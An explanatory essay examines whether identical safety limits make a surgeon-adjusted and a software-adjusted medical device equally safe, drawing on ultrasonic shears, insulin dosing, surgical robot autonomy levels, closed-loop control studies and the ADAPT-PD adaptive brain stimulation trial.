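# Surgeon or software: does patients' safety depend on who adjusts a medical device when the safety limits are the same?

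## Device settings, safety limits and who adjusts them

Many medical devices have settings that need adjusting during treatment, such as a ventilator's pressure, an insulin pump's dose rate or a cutting instrument's power. Clinicians used to make nearly all of these adjustments, but on a growing number of devices software now makes some of them.

A surgical energy instrument cuts tissue and seals small blood vessels in one action, usually by heating them. A manufacturer could sell one in two versions that deliver power only between the same minimum and maximum. The surgeon sets the power on one version, and software sets it on the other from a reading of the tissue in the jaws. According to the same-limits argument, patients should be equally safe with both because neither can exceed the maximum. People who dispute this argument are often disputing different things: how many patients get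 hurt, what a manufacturer can prove beforehand, who has to answer for an injury, or whether a person ought to be making the choice at all.

### A real pair of instruments

Ultrasonic shears are a fairly close counterpart to the imagined pair. A surgeon closes them on tissue like scissors, and one blade vibrates fast enough to cut the tissue and coagulate it (clot it to prevent bleeding). Ethicon, the Johnson & Johnson company that makes the Harmonic line of shears, sold a generator on which the surgeon sets the power by hand. According to Ethicon's *Generator 300 System User Manual* (2012), surgeons can set the "minimum" power at any level from 1 to 5, while the "maximum" always stays at 5. The generator starts with the minimum at 3. Turning the power down makes the shears cut more slowly but coagulate more, which gives the surgeon better control of bleeding.

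In 2012 Ethicon introduced shears with Adaptive Tissue Technology, an algorithm that controls the power output. *Haronis ACE Laparoscopic 5mm Diameter Shears 36cm Length + Adaptive Tissue Technology* (2012), Ethicon's filing with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), available online from Innolitics, describes the algorithm. A memory chip in the shears stores the algorithm's parameters, and the generator reads them. While the surgeon is cutting, the generator monitors the thermal condition of the blade. When little or no tissue remains between the blade and the pad opposite it, the generator reduces the current and switches to a higher-pitched tone to alert the surgeon.

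The 2012 algorithm does less than the imagined software. As Ethicon described it, it only turns the power down, and only in one kind of situation. The surgeon still decides where to place the jaws, how hard to squeeze and when to press the switch. The generator for the later Harmonic 1100 shears adjusts its power more generally. But according to the FDA record that Innolitics republishes, the surgeon chooses between two buttons. One cuts fastest and suits vessels up to 5 mm across, and the other cuts more slowly, seals more strongly and suits vessels up to 7 mm.

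In its press release, Ethicon (2012) credited the shears' algorithm with reducing thermal spread, the width of heat-damaged tissue beside the cut, by 23% compared with the previous model (1.7 mm against 2.2 mm), and cutting time by 21% (4.5 seconds against 5.7). Both figures come from pigs. Ethicon had also redesigned and coated the blade and changed the pad material, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from the software. The FDA filing contained bench and animal tests but no data from patients.

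An Olympus instrument allows a closer comparison because either the software or the surgeon can stop its output. According to its quick guide, hosted on ManualsHive, a function called Intelligent Tissue Monitoring detects when the tissue is cut and stops the output automatically. When the function is off, the surgeon has to stop the output by releasing the hand switch. The instrument and the energy are the same in both cases. However, the software controls only when the output stops, and the surgeon still sets the output level with plus and minus buttons.

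### Settings, limits and loops

A *setting* is an adjustable quantity on a device, and its *safety limits* are the lowest and highest values it may take, whoever adjusts it. Under *manual adjustment* a clinician chooses each change of the setting within the limits. Under *automatic adjustment* software chooses each change. Either way there is an *adjustment rule*, the way in which the person or the program gets from what is observed to a value of the setting. If *u* is the power, *y* whatever the adjuster observes, and *L* and *H* the limits, then

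*u* = *f*(*y*), with *L* ≤ *u* ≤ *H*.

Two versions with the same limits *L* and *H* may have quite different rules *f*, and may also use different observations *y*. For example, a surgeon can see the tissue change colour and knows what lies behind it, while the generator of the adaptive shears receives a thermal reading of its own blade.

A *closed-loop device* measures something in the patient, changes its output in response, and measures again. An automatic insulin pump, for example, measures the patient's glucose, adjusts the dose and measures the glucose again. Heather Agler, a deputy office director at the FDA, places such pumps on a spectrum between full human control and full autonomy, along with closed-loop anaesthesia and ventilators that adjust themselves to the patient's condition (Agler 2026, *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*). A program that lowered the power four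 seconds into every cut, whatever was happening in the jaws, would be automatic but not closed-loop, because it would measure nothing. The adaptive shears are a borderline case because the generator takes its measurements from the blade, and these reflect the tissue only indirectly.

Who sets the limits also matters. The maker sets the outer limits. Ethicon, for example, built a range of 1 to 5 into its generator. The surgeon picks a level within that range, and the leaflet that comes with each instrument recommends a starting level. On the adaptive shears, the maker rather than the surgeon also sets the parameters on the chip. On some other devices, the clinician sets narrower limits for each patient within the maker's range. For instance, a neurologist programming an adaptive brain stimulator sets the lowest and highest stimulation strength.

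"The same limits" can mean the maker's limits or the limits that apply to a particular patient. Suppose a surgeon using the manual version beside a nerve would never go above level 3, while the automatic version is free to use the whole range from 1 to 5 at the same spot. The two versions share the maker's limits but have different limits for this patient. The comparison is fair to the same-limits argument only if both sets of limits match, so the two imagined versions should be understood to have the same maker's range, narrowed in the same way for the same patient.

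Even then, the limits set only a minimum and maximum power level. Ethicon states in its manual that the effect on tissue also depends on grip force, tissue tension, tissue type, disease and surgical technique.

### Levels of autonomy

Researchers grade surgical robots by how much of the work the machine does by itself. The scale comes from self-driving vehicles, and *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes six levels, from 0 (no autonomy) to 5 (full autonomy). The most useful application of the scale is *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, a review by Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) that uses Levels 1 to 5. The table takes its examples for Levels 1 to 3 from that review.

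| Level | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The surgeon does everything, without a robot | Ordinary hand instruments |
| 1, robot assistance | The robot moves only as the surgeon moves it | da Vinci, which a surgeon drives from a console |
| 2, task autonomy | The robot carries out a preprogrammed action for one task | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a waterjet along a planned map |
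| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot also produces a plan for the individual patient, which the surgeon approves and then watches it execute | TSolution One, which mills bone for knee and hip implants |
| 4, high autonomy | The robot does a whole procedure with minimal intervention | Disputed |
| 5, full autonomy | No human takes part | None |

Lee and colleagues screened 37,981 records in FDA databases and found 49 distinct surgical robots that the agency cleared between 2015 and 2023, including older robots that received new clearances in that period. They put 42 of them (86%) at Level 1, four at Level 2, three at Level 3 and none at Level 4 or 5. These are shares of robot models, not of operations. A single researcher did the screening, but so many robots were at Level 1 that regrading a few would not change the overall pattern. Only 19 of the 49 came with clinical test data, including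 all three Level 3 robots.

Graders disagree about the higher levels. *Surgery 4.0*, a paper from August 2026, places robotic bone milling at Level 4, along with laser eye surgery and radiosurgery, in which a machine delivers a planned dose of radiation to a target in the head. Lee and colleagues put bone milling at Level 3. In all three procedures, the clinician approves a plan and supervises while the machine acts on tissue. The disagreement seems to be about what earns a high grade. Lee and colleagues count a robot as Level 3 if it can generate a plan for the particular patient, whereas *Surgery 4.0* seems to give more weight to whether the machine acts on tissue without a hand guiding it. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review from January 2026, repeats the 6% figure for Level 3 and wrongly gives suturing as an example of what those robots do. The three robots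 mill bone, guide prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles.

Surgeons still control robotic operations in hospitals in late 2026, according to Nordqvist's (2026) *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*. Robots act by themselves only in bounded steps, such as milling bone to an approved plan. In 2025, a Johns Hopkins robot called SRT-H completed a 17-task gallbladder procedure on eight organs outside the body, but autonomous surgery of that kind remains preclinical.

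The scale grades a whole robot, however, so it is a poor guide to who adjusts a particular setting. The review places the Senhance robot, whose features include automatic camera control, at Level 2. In May 2026 its maker, Asensus Surgical, obtained FDA clearance to seal vessels with an ultrasonic instrument that the robot holds. The surgeon switches the energy on with a foot pedal, according to Innolitics' *Senhance Ultrasonic System* (2026). Asensus compared the instrument with Ethicon's adaptive shears, which are hand-held and so have no robotic autonomy, but software changes their power. Software may therefore adjust a given setting on a device with a low level of autonomy and not on one with a high level. The level doesn't measure danger either, since Lee and colleagues note that risk depends on the procedure.

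A technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, has a finer scheme that separates four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring. With the shears, when the tissue has gone, software monitors the blade, selects the lower power and executes the change, and the surgeon learns of it from the tone.

### Four separate questions

With the two versions and their limits fixed, "does it matter who adjusts?" breaks up into four questions.

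1. Do patients come to harm equally often with both versions?
2. Can anyone show, before the automatic version is in general use, that it is as safe as the manual one?
3. Who answers for an adjustment that injures a patient, whether by taking the blame, giving an explanation or paying?
4. Does it matter morally who makes the adjustment, even if everything else is equal?

Autonomy could increase or reduce harm. Agler lists greater consistency and less fatigue among its possible benefits. The risks she names include errors that the machine carries out before the user can interrupt, and failure to adapt to unusual anatomy. Suppose these effects cancel out. In an invented example, surgeons use each version on 10,000 patients, and 20 patients in each group suffer a burn to a neighbouring organ, a rate of 0.2%. Both versions then harm patients equally often.

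Possibly nobody could have known this in advance. Suppose the manufacturer had tried the automatic version in 300 operations before selling it and seen no burns. A standard statistical rule of thumb puts the highest rate compatible with zero events in *n* cases, at 95% confidence, at about 3/*n*. Here that is 1%, five times the true rate, so the trial would have been consistent with equal safety but also with much worse safety. A bench test could have shown that the software never sends power above the maximum, which is useful, but not how often patients get burned at lower powers. Regulators also treat the change as significant, and Agler warns manufacturers that adding autonomy may move a device into a stricter class.

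Equal burn rates also don't settle who is responsible for the burns. In each of the 20 burns with the manual version, a surgeon chose the power and can explain why, but in the 20 with the automatic version, nobody in the room chose it. Engineers wrote the adjustment rule, perhaps years earlier, the company put it on a chip, and the surgeon decided to use the instrument and pressed the switch. The burn rate doesn't determine how to divide the blame among them. Conversely, a contract requiring the company to compensate every patient burned by the automatic version would settle who pays without reducing the number of burns.

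If a large enough trial proved that the software burned 10 patients in 10,000 while surgeons burned 20, and the company paid for all the software's burns, some people would still think that a patient is owed a human judgement about how much heat goes into her body. Others would think she is owed the smallest chance of a burn, and that the rest is sentiment. More trials could not settle this disagreement, because both sides would already agree on what the trials found. Believing that a person ought to decide is also no evidence that people burn fewer patients. Who gets burned also bears on the moral question, and the totals do not show this. The 10 patients burned by the software need not be among the 20 whom surgeons would have burned. Some may have unusual anatomy and would have been treated safely by a surgeon, so switching to the software would spare some patients and injure others who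 would have been fine.

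## The argument that identical limits mean identical safety

Written out in steps, the same-limits argument looks like this:

1. Every setting inside the safety limits carries an acceptable risk.
2. The surgeon and the software both stay inside the limits.
3. So every setting that either of them reaches carries an acceptable risk.
4. So patients' safety does not depend on who adjusts.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, but step 4 does not follow from step 3, because two risks can both be acceptable and still differ in size. Steps 1 and 2 are factual claims about a particular device, and they are often less accurate than they seem. The argument still has some merit, because a limit on maximum power holds whether the surgeon is tired or the software has a bug, and a bench test can confirm it.

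### Whether every permitted setting is acceptably safe

Insulin dosing shows that a permitted range can include settings that are unsafe for a particular patient. A common formula for a mealtime dose divides the grams of carbohydrate in the meal by one number, CR, divides the excess of blood glucose over its target by another, CF, and adds the results. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, took 5 to 50 as the reasonable range for CR and 1 to 31 for CF. For a 60-gram meal, a CR of 5 adds 12 units of insulin to the dose and a CR of 50 adds 1.2. A tenfold range makes sense across a population because patients differ, but no single patient could safely use all of it. For the simulated adult in the 2017 study, low values of CR caused frequent hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood glucose) and high values left glucose too high.

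A doctor can narrow the range for one patient, and the researchers gave their imaginary doctor a first guess of 8.5 to 11 for CR and 10 to 15 for CF. Part of this narrower range is still dangerous. For the same 60-gram meal, with glucose 60 mg/dL above target, a CR of 10 and a CF of 12.5, close to the best values for this adult, give a dose of 10.8 units. A CR of 8.5 and a CF of 10, which the doctor's range also permits, give 13.1 units, and those values caused frequent hypoglycaemia in the simulation.

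A setting that suits a patient in the morning may also stop suiting her by evening. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) recommends that designers allow for differences between patients and for changes within one patient, such as a worsening disease, a daily rhythm or the effect of another drug.

Limits on a setting's level don't limit how long it stays there. An instrument delivering 30 watts puts out 120 joules in 4 seconds and 360 joules in 12. The FDA therefore suggests that designers consider constraints besides upper and lower limits, including the rate of change and the total delivered over time. That total should include anything already delivered that the body has not yet responded to.

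Because insulin takes time to act, a pump can stay within its limits and still reach a point where it can no longer prevent low glucose. Suppose an insulin pump may deliver anything from zero to a fixed maximum, and has run at the maximum for an hour. The patient's glucose is a normal 90 mg/dL, but the insulin already under her skin will lower it by another 40. Even if the pump now drops to zero, her glucose will fall to 50 unless she eats something.

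*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the general form of this problem. When a controller's inputs have limits, some states may look safe even though every permitted input eventually leads to a violation. Engineers therefore look for a smaller, "control-invariant" set of states, within which at least one adjustment rule can keep the system indefinitely. Another rule with the same input limits may let the system leave the set.

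The same limit can also protect patients less well when they are checked less often, which favours software. Suppose a patient's glucose must not fall below 70 mg/dL and can drop by 20 between checks. A reading of 75 is then too low, and each check must require at least 90. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) proves that a suitably tightened constraint at each check is enough to protect the patient until the next one. Software that checks every five minutes needs a much smaller margin than a nurse who checks every hour. If both use the same untightened limit, the nurse's patient is more exposed between checks.

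Separate limits on two settings also permit every combination of values within those limits. The FDA gives the example of a device that controls blood pressure with one drug and depth of anaesthesia with another. Anaesthetics can lower blood pressure, so the two halves of the device interfere with each other, and the patient's pressure could swing badly while both doses stay within their limits.

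A manufacturer could make step 1 true by narrowing the limits until every remaining setting was acceptable for every patient at every moment, but that would often remove settings that some patients need. Manufacturers often leave the limits wide because they expect a skilled person to choose within them, as Ethicon does with its levels 1 to 5. Wide limits are safe only in combination with that skill, so a company that replaces the surgeon with software and keeps the same limits still has to supply the skill.

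### Whether both stay inside the same limits

The two imagined versions of the surgical instrument start with the same limits, but keeping them the same during an operation is harder. As a surgeon nears a nerve, she may decide not to go above level 3, and that new limit applies immediately. The automatic version keeps its old limit until somebody enters a new one. A surgeon in a hurry can also abandon a limit she chose ten minutes earlier, while software keeps the limit it was given.

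It also matters who can change the limits. The FDA asks manufacturers to consider whether technicians or other staff can configure a closed-loop device, and to state whether the device picks its own treatment target. A hospital technician who widens a range on a shared generator changes it for every later patient. The FDA also warns that a device may deliver a different quantity from the one its algorithm set. Limiting what the patient receives therefore requires a measurement or a physical stop at the output, because a limit in the software restricts only the quantity the software sets.

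A false sensor reading can harm a patient even if the device's settings stay within the safety limits. According to *Synthetic biomedical data generation in support of In Silico Clinical Trials*, a paper on testing devices with simulated patients, clinical staff may recognise and ignore a brief sensor failure, but a closed-loop controller will accept the false value and may change the therapy as a result. Designers can add software to detect such faults, but it catches only the ones they anticipated.

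*Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of 6-month day-and-night automated closed-loop insulin* is a trial protocol for children and adolescents that includes sensible precautions, but these could miss a false sensor reading. The system capped the infusion rate and suspended insulin when the sensor read 4.3 mmol/L or less or when glucose was falling rapidly. Suppose the sensor read 2 mmol/L too high while the child's true glucose was steady at 2.4, which is dangerously low. The sensor would show 4.4, and the pump could go on delivering insulin at a permitted rate. The protocol called for recalibration only when the sensor and a finger-prick test differed by more than 3.0 mmol/L, so this error would not trigger it. The pump also had a separate low-glucose cut-off, initially at 3.9 mmol/L, but it relied on the same sensor.

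*Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, a review of devices that automatically infuse drugs to raise blood pressure, warns that good average control is not enough to show that such a device is safe at the bedside. A lost pressure signal, an algorithm that overreacts to noise and a pump that carries out commands late can all produce the same dangerous pattern of blood pressure. In each case the dose could remain within its limits.

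Designers have two main protections against these problems, and neither is a limit on the setting. *Entrance criteria* are the information that a device must have about the patient, the equipment or the surroundings before automatic adjustment may begin. An insulin pump might require a recent finger-prick reading, for example. Safety limits restrict the setting *u*, whereas entrance criteria restrict the situations in which the software may choose *u*. Entrance criteria can make automatic adjustment look safer than it is, because if they exclude patients with unreadable tissue and surgeons treat those patients by hand, the surgeons' results include the hardest cases.

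The *fallback mode* is the state a device enters when it detects a fault and stops adjusting itself. In the insulin trial, the pump went back to the patient's preprogrammed rate within 30 minutes if the sensor or the controlling phone dropped out. That rate is inside the limits, but it doesn't respond to the patient's current glucose level. Switching off, the obvious fallback for a surgical instrument, could leave a blood vessel bleeding if it happened halfway through sealing, so even the lowest output is not always the safest. Safety then depends heavily on how quickly a clinician notices and takes over.

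Some devices also have a backup rule that takes over before a fault occurs, whenever the main rule proposes a forbidden action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) proves that, for any adjustment rule, the chance of a safety violation without the backup is at most the chance with it plus the chance that the rule ever proposes a forbidden action. Suppose one rule triggers the backup in 5% of operations and another in 0.1%. The two could look equally safe while the backup works, but if it fails, the bound permits up to 5 extra violations per 100 operations with the first rule and 0.1 with the second.

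### Acceptable risk and equal risk

Suppose that steps 1 and 2 are true after all. Let *h*(*u*, *x*) be the probability of harm when the setting is *u* and the patient's state is *x*. The limits *L* and *H* cap the worst case, which is

*W* = the largest value of *h*(*u*, *x*) over all patients *x* and all settings *u* from *L* to *H*.

The average harm also depends on the adjustment rule *f*, which turns the observation *y* into a setting:

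*R*(*f*) = the average of *h*(*f*(*y*), *x*) over the patients treated.

Since *f*(*y*) always lies between *L* and *H*, *R*(*f*) can never exceed *W*, whatever the rule. The same-limits argument is therefore right that two adjusters with identical limits have the same upper bound on harm. But *R*(*f*) depends on the rule, so the harm they cause can still differ below that bound.

An invented example shows how large the difference might be. Suppose 90% of patients are ordinary and have a 1% risk of harm at high power. The other 10% are fragile, with an 8% risk at high power and a 1% risk at low power. Everyone gets high power unless the adjuster recognises them as fragile. Surgeons recognise 70% of fragile patients, so the overall risk with manual adjustment is

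0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × (0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 8%) = 1.21%.

The table compares this with two possible programs.

| Adjuster | Fragile patients recognised | Harm among fragile patients | Harm among all patients | Expected harms in 10,000 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeons | 70% | 3.1% | 1.21% | 121 |
| Better software | 95% | 1.35% | 1.035% | 103.5 |
| Worse software | 40% | 5.2% | 1.42% | 142 |

All three adjusters use only the two permitted powers, and the worst case is 8% for each. We therefore cannot tell from the limits which is safest. The limits also give no reason to prefer the surgeon, because the better software outperforms her.

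So far the example has assumed that nobody mistakes an ordinary patient for a fragile one. Suppose that low power harms 3% of ordinary patients, say because the operation takes longer and they lose more blood. If the better software wrongly gives low power to a share *q* of ordinary patients, its overall risk rises by 0.9 × 2% × *q*. Its advantage of 0.175 percentage points over surgeons who make no such mistakes disappears once *q* reaches about 10%. A company that advertised only the 95% recognition rate would therefore leave out an error rate that also affects patients' safety.

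The extra assumption also makes it hard to define "acceptable". Suppose a hospital accepts any risk up to 2%. High power is then unacceptable for fragile patients, whose risk is 8%, and low power is unacceptable for ordinary patients, whose risk is 3%. No power is acceptable for everybody, so no choice of limits can make step 1 true. The hospital can make it true by accepting risks of up to 8%. But then a perfect adjuster, with an average risk of 1%, counts as acceptably safe, and so does one who gives every patient the wrong power, with an average risk of 3.5%.

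Thomas and colleagues found evidence of this kind of gap using their simulated diabetic adult. They gave two learning programs the same daily treatment records and had each choose among 27 smaller ranges of CR and CF. All 27 lay inside the doctor's range, so neither program could leave it. One program picked the range it predicted would control glucose best, on a scale that penalised low glucose twice as heavily as high. The other, more cautious program first ran statistical tests at 95% confidence and discarded every range that it could not show to be at least as good as the doctor's at avoiding hypoglycaemia. If no range passed, it kept the doctor's range.

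The program without the tests often chose ranges that made hypoglycaemia more common. The cautious program never did this in 200 simulated trials, though it occasionally did when the researchers removed a technique that steadied its estimates. The program without the tests became safer with more data, and with about 75 days of records it chose safely at least 95% of the time. The cautious program did not often propose any change until it had 100 to 150 days of records.

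Thomas and colleagues considered whether the doctor's range, rather than the tests, had kept the cautious program safe. They concluded that it had not, because the range contained dangerous settings that the other program kept finding. The experiment involved one simulated patient and no human adjuster, so it does not show whether people or programs choose better. But it does provide a counterexample to step 4, which is enough to refute that step as a general claim.

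The invented example also illustrates the earlier point that totals don't show who gets hurt. In 10,000 operations there are 1,000 fragile patients, of whom surgeons miss 300 and the better software misses 50. If all 50 are among the 300, switching to the software makes nobody's risk worse. If surgeons would have recognised all 50, the switch raises those patients' risk from 1% to 8%, which adds an expected 3.5 harms, while the 300 patients surgeons would have missed suffer an expected 21 fewer. The software's overall rate of harm is 1.035% in both cases.

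*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this difference measurable. It counts a patient as harmed by an action if she does worse than she would have done under another, and it distinguishes how often harm occurs from how severe it is. It also shows that a rule can have the best expected outcome and still fail to protect individuals. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) looks for treatment rules that keep the frequency of such harm below a chosen cap α. It notes that treating a random fraction α of patients would meet the cap but would be a poor rule, because most people who need the treatment would go without it. So rules that meet the same cap on harm can still differ in quality, and rules that meet the same cap on a device setting can differ even more.

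Device testers therefore have to test the rule as well as the limits. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* describes one way to do this for closed-loop devices. Testers build a mathematical model of the patient, vary its parameters widely to create many synthetic patients, and run the controller on each one.

### Faults that reach every patient at once

Two adjusters can pose different dangers even if they cause the same average harm. Suppose that with one adjuster, each patient in 10,000 operations has an independent 1% risk of harm. The expected number of patients harmed is 100, with a standard deviation of about 10, so the total will nearly always be between 70 and 130. With the other, there is a 1% chance that a single fault harms all 10,000 patients, and otherwise nobody is harmed. The expected number is again 100, but the standard deviation is about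 995.

Most real cases lie somewhere in between. If *n* patients each have a risk *p*, and the correlation between any two outcomes is *ρ*, the standard deviation of the total is

√(*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)).

The independent case is *ρ* = 0 and the shared fault is *ρ* = 1. Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.01 increases the standard deviation from about 10 to about 100.

Software seems especially prone to shared faults because every copy of a version has the same adjustment rule. A mistake in the rule, or in an update, reaches every hospital that installs it. When the rule is wrong, the consistency that Agler counts among autonomy's benefits leads to a shared fault.

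But surgeons' errors are correlated too, because surgeons learn from the same textbooks, attend the same manufacturers' courses and copy the habits of whoever trained them. If Ethicon's leaflet for an instrument recommended too high a starting level, many surgeons would start too high. Suppose 100 surgeons perform 100 operations each, and a correlation of 0.01 links only the patients of the same surgeon. By the formula, the standard deviation is then about 14, not much more than if the patients' outcomes were independent. If the same correlation links all the patients because all the surgeons learned the same wrong lesson, the standard deviation is about 100, the same as for software with that correlation.

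I expect software errors to be more correlated than surgeons' errors, though how much more is an empirical question. Surgeons who have learned the same wrong lesson see different patients, and some will notice the mistake and change what they do, whereas copies of a fixed program will all keep making it. But the manufacturer can correct every copy with one update, while retraining a generation of surgeons takes years.

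A single patient faces a 1% risk in either of the two extreme cases and has no obvious reason to prefer one. A hospital or regulator has good reasons to care about the spread. Surgeons can treat 100 injuries over a year much more easily than thousands at once. Safety trials are also less informative when failures are linked, because the 3/*n* rule of thumb assumes independent operations. If a dormant fault appears only after a certain date or software update, testers learn nothing about it from 300 clean operations beforehand.

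A shared fault is at least easy to notice. If every patient started to bleed on the table, surgeons would stop using the instrument within a day. The number of injured patients would reach 10,000 only if the injuries were slow to appear. At 10,000 operations a year, a fault whose injuries took a week to show would affect about 190 patients before the first complaint.

Limits are also most useful against shared faults. In the example with fragile patients, a bug that gave everyone high power would raise the overall risk to 1.7%, or 170 expected harms in 10,000 operations. Even a bug that gave every patient the wrong power would cause 350 expected harms. A fault could harm all 10,000 patients only if some permitted setting is certain to injure or the fault bypasses the limits. A manufacturer can make a bypass less likely by enforcing the limits with a separate circuit that the adjusting software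 cannot change.

### When the argument holds

The same-limits argument is sound for harms that the limits rule out completely. The FDA gives the example of a machine that delivers oxygen with anaesthetic gas and should never let the oxygen fall below 21%, roughly its share of ordinary air. If the machine reliably enforces that minimum, neither a clinician nor a program can harm a patient by choosing a mixture with too little oxygen. The patient may still be harmed by too much anaesthetic, which the oxygen limit does not prevent.

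For a treatment that unfolds over time, the corresponding condition is that every permitted sequence of settings keeps the patient safe. *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (2026) proves a result of this kind. It restricts a learning program to a family of controllers that keep the system within a set of safe states whatever permitted action the program takes, so the program can safely learn by trial and error. However, the proof needs equations for the system's behaviour and a bound on how abruptly the signal the system follows can change. Engineers can often supply these for a machine, but this is much harder for a human body.

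Designers can also guarantee the outcome directly, leaving the adjuster free to act differently with each patient. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (2026) defines a guarantee that all safety constraints hold throughout a period with at least a chosen probability, in every environment that seemed plausible at the start. The guarantee covers every decision the controller makes, including those that depend on what it has observed. If a surgeon and a program both met such a guarantee at 99%, patients would have the same assurance with either, though the actual violation rates could be 0.2% and 0.9%.

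Two adjusters with the same ceiling are also equally safe if they use the same rule. A nurse who follows a fixed table for changing an infusion rate and a program that applies the same table to the same readings will choose the same doses. Their rates of harm would match even with wider limits, so the limits don't explain the equal safety. The two must also adjust at the same times. The FDA describes a table that clinicians tested with hourly adjustments and that a device then applies more often, and it advises manufacturers to consider whether the faster updates affect safety. For example, if a drug takes 40 minutes to act, a program that checks every minute could raise the dose repeatedly before the first increase had worked.

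The argument also holds approximately when the limits are narrow enough. For each patient, take the difference in risk between the riskiest and the safest permitted setting, and let *D* be the average of these differences. No two adjusters who stay within the limits can differ in average harm by more than *D*. In the invented example *D* is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 7% = 2.5 percentage points, or 250 harms in 10,000 operations, which is far too many to ignore. If a manufacturer could reduce *D* to 0.01 points, the choice of adjuster could change the expected number of harms by at most one in 10,000 operations. The automatic version would then spare the surgeon some effort but could do little for patients' safety. Software can reduce harm substantially only on a device where the choice of setting matters, and on such a device a bad adjustment rule can also increase harm.

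## Studies comparing manual and automatic adjustment

There seems to be no published trial in which surgeons and software adjusted the same cutting instrument within the same limits. The nearest evidence comes from trials of brain stimulation, insulin and oxygen, where software now makes adjustments that patients, doctors or nurses used to make. These trials seldom change only who makes the adjustments. The software usually adjusts far more often than the person did, and in the trial that seems closest to a comparison under the same limits, the manual setting stayed fixed.

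### Adaptive brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease

People with Parkinson's disease move slowly and stiffly, and many have a tremor. Drugs help, but the relief rises and falls with each dose, and too much treatment causes involuntary movements called dyskinesias. In deep brain stimulation, a surgeon implants thin wires deep in the brain, and an implanted stimulator sends electrical pulses through them. In the standard form, called continuous stimulation, a clinician sets the strength at a clinic visit and it stays fixed. In the adaptive form, the clinician sets a lower and an upper limit, and software in the stimulator adjusts the strength between them.

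The software responds to electrical rhythms in the brain near the wires. Rhythms of 8 to 30 cycles per second tend to grow stronger when the drugs wear off and weaker when drugs or stimulation are working. ADAPT-PD is the main trial of the adaptive form, and Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues (2024), in *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy*, describe how its clinicians set up the software. For the slower of its two modes, called dual threshold, they followed these steps:

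1. With the patient off medication, find the highest safe strength that controls the symptoms with few side effects. This is the upper limit, *H*.
2. With the patient on medication, find the lowest strength that still controls the symptoms. This is the lower limit, *L*.
3. With the patient off medication again, set the strength to *L* and average the brain signal over 30 seconds. The average becomes the upper signal threshold, *T*₁.
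4. Set the strength to *H* and average the signal again. This gives the lower signal threshold, *T*₂.

From then on, the software compares the current signal *y* with the two thresholds. It raises the strength if *y* is above *T*₁, by default at a rate of (*H* − *L*)/2.5 per minute. It lowers the strength at half that rate if *y* is below *T*₂, and leaves it unchanged if *y* is in between. Suppose the limits are 2 and 3 milliamps. When a patient's morning pill wears off and her signal climbs above *T*₁, the strength rises by 0.4 milliamps a minute until the signal falls back or the strength reaches 3.

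The other mode, single threshold, switches to *H* when the signal is above one threshold and to *L* when it is below, moving between the limits in a quarter of a second. Its designers wanted to cut short the long bursts of rhythmic activity that accompany symptoms. Some earlier studies let the software turn stimulation down to zero, and in at least one of them symptoms sometimes returned. The ADAPT-PD clinicians therefore chose a lower limit for each patient at which treatment still worked.

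The trial enrolled 68 people in the US, Canada and Europe who were already stable on continuous stimulation. They spent 30 days on their existing settings, and clinicians then took up to two months to set up and refine the adaptive ones. Of the 45 patients who reached the evaluation, 30 could use both modes. Those 30 tried each mode for 30 days, in random order and without knowing which one was on.

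*Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (Bronte-Stewart, Beudel and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The main measure was "good on-time", the hours in a day when symptoms were well controlled without troublesome dyskinesias, which patients recorded in a diary. The trial would succeed if at least half the patients did not lose much good on-time. The researchers added a threshold of two hours a day afterwards, and the published success rates depend on it. For example, a patient who lost an hour and three-quarters every day would have counted as a success. The other figures in the table come from *BrainSense™ and Adaptive DBS (aDBS)*, an overview by Medtronic, which makes the stimulator.

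| Measure, against continuous stimulation | Dual threshold (40 patients) | Single threshold (35 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who lost less than 2 hours of good on-time a day | 91% | 79% |
| Average change in good on-time | +1.3 hours a day | +0.6 hours a day |
| Average change in time with poorly controlled symptoms | −1.6 hours a day | −0.7 hours a day |
| Patients with a side effect of stimulation in 30 days | 5 (12.5%) | 8 (22.9%) |

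None of these side effects was serious, and 44 of the 45 patients chose to stay on adaptive stimulation. While clinicians were still setting up the software, 12 patients had worse Parkinson's symptoms and 13 had dyskinesias, so finding the right limits for a patient evidently carries some risk. Medtronic's overview gives no comparable count of side effects for the 30 days on continuous stimulation, so readers cannot tell from it whether adaptive stimulation caused more or fewer.

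ADAPT-PD is a weaker test of the same-limits argument than its design first suggests. The manual treatment used a single strength that a clinician had chosen some time before, so there was no manual range for the software's range to match. The software could use strengths the patient's old treatment never reached. Clinicians also spent up to two months adjusting the adaptive settings but left the continuous settings alone, which could account for part of the gain. Patients knew when they had switched to adaptive stimulation, and they kept the diaries themselves. Medtronic lists "Not an RCT" (randomised controlled trial) first among the study's limitations and accepts that it cannot claim adaptive stimulation is better.

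Patients who did badly during setup also left before the evaluation. Clinicians managed to set up the adaptive form in 45 of 52 patients. Counting as failures those of the 52 who never reached a mode's evaluation lowers the success rate from 91% to about 70% for dual threshold and from 79% to about 53% for single threshold. The single-threshold rate is then only just above the trial's own 50% success criterion.

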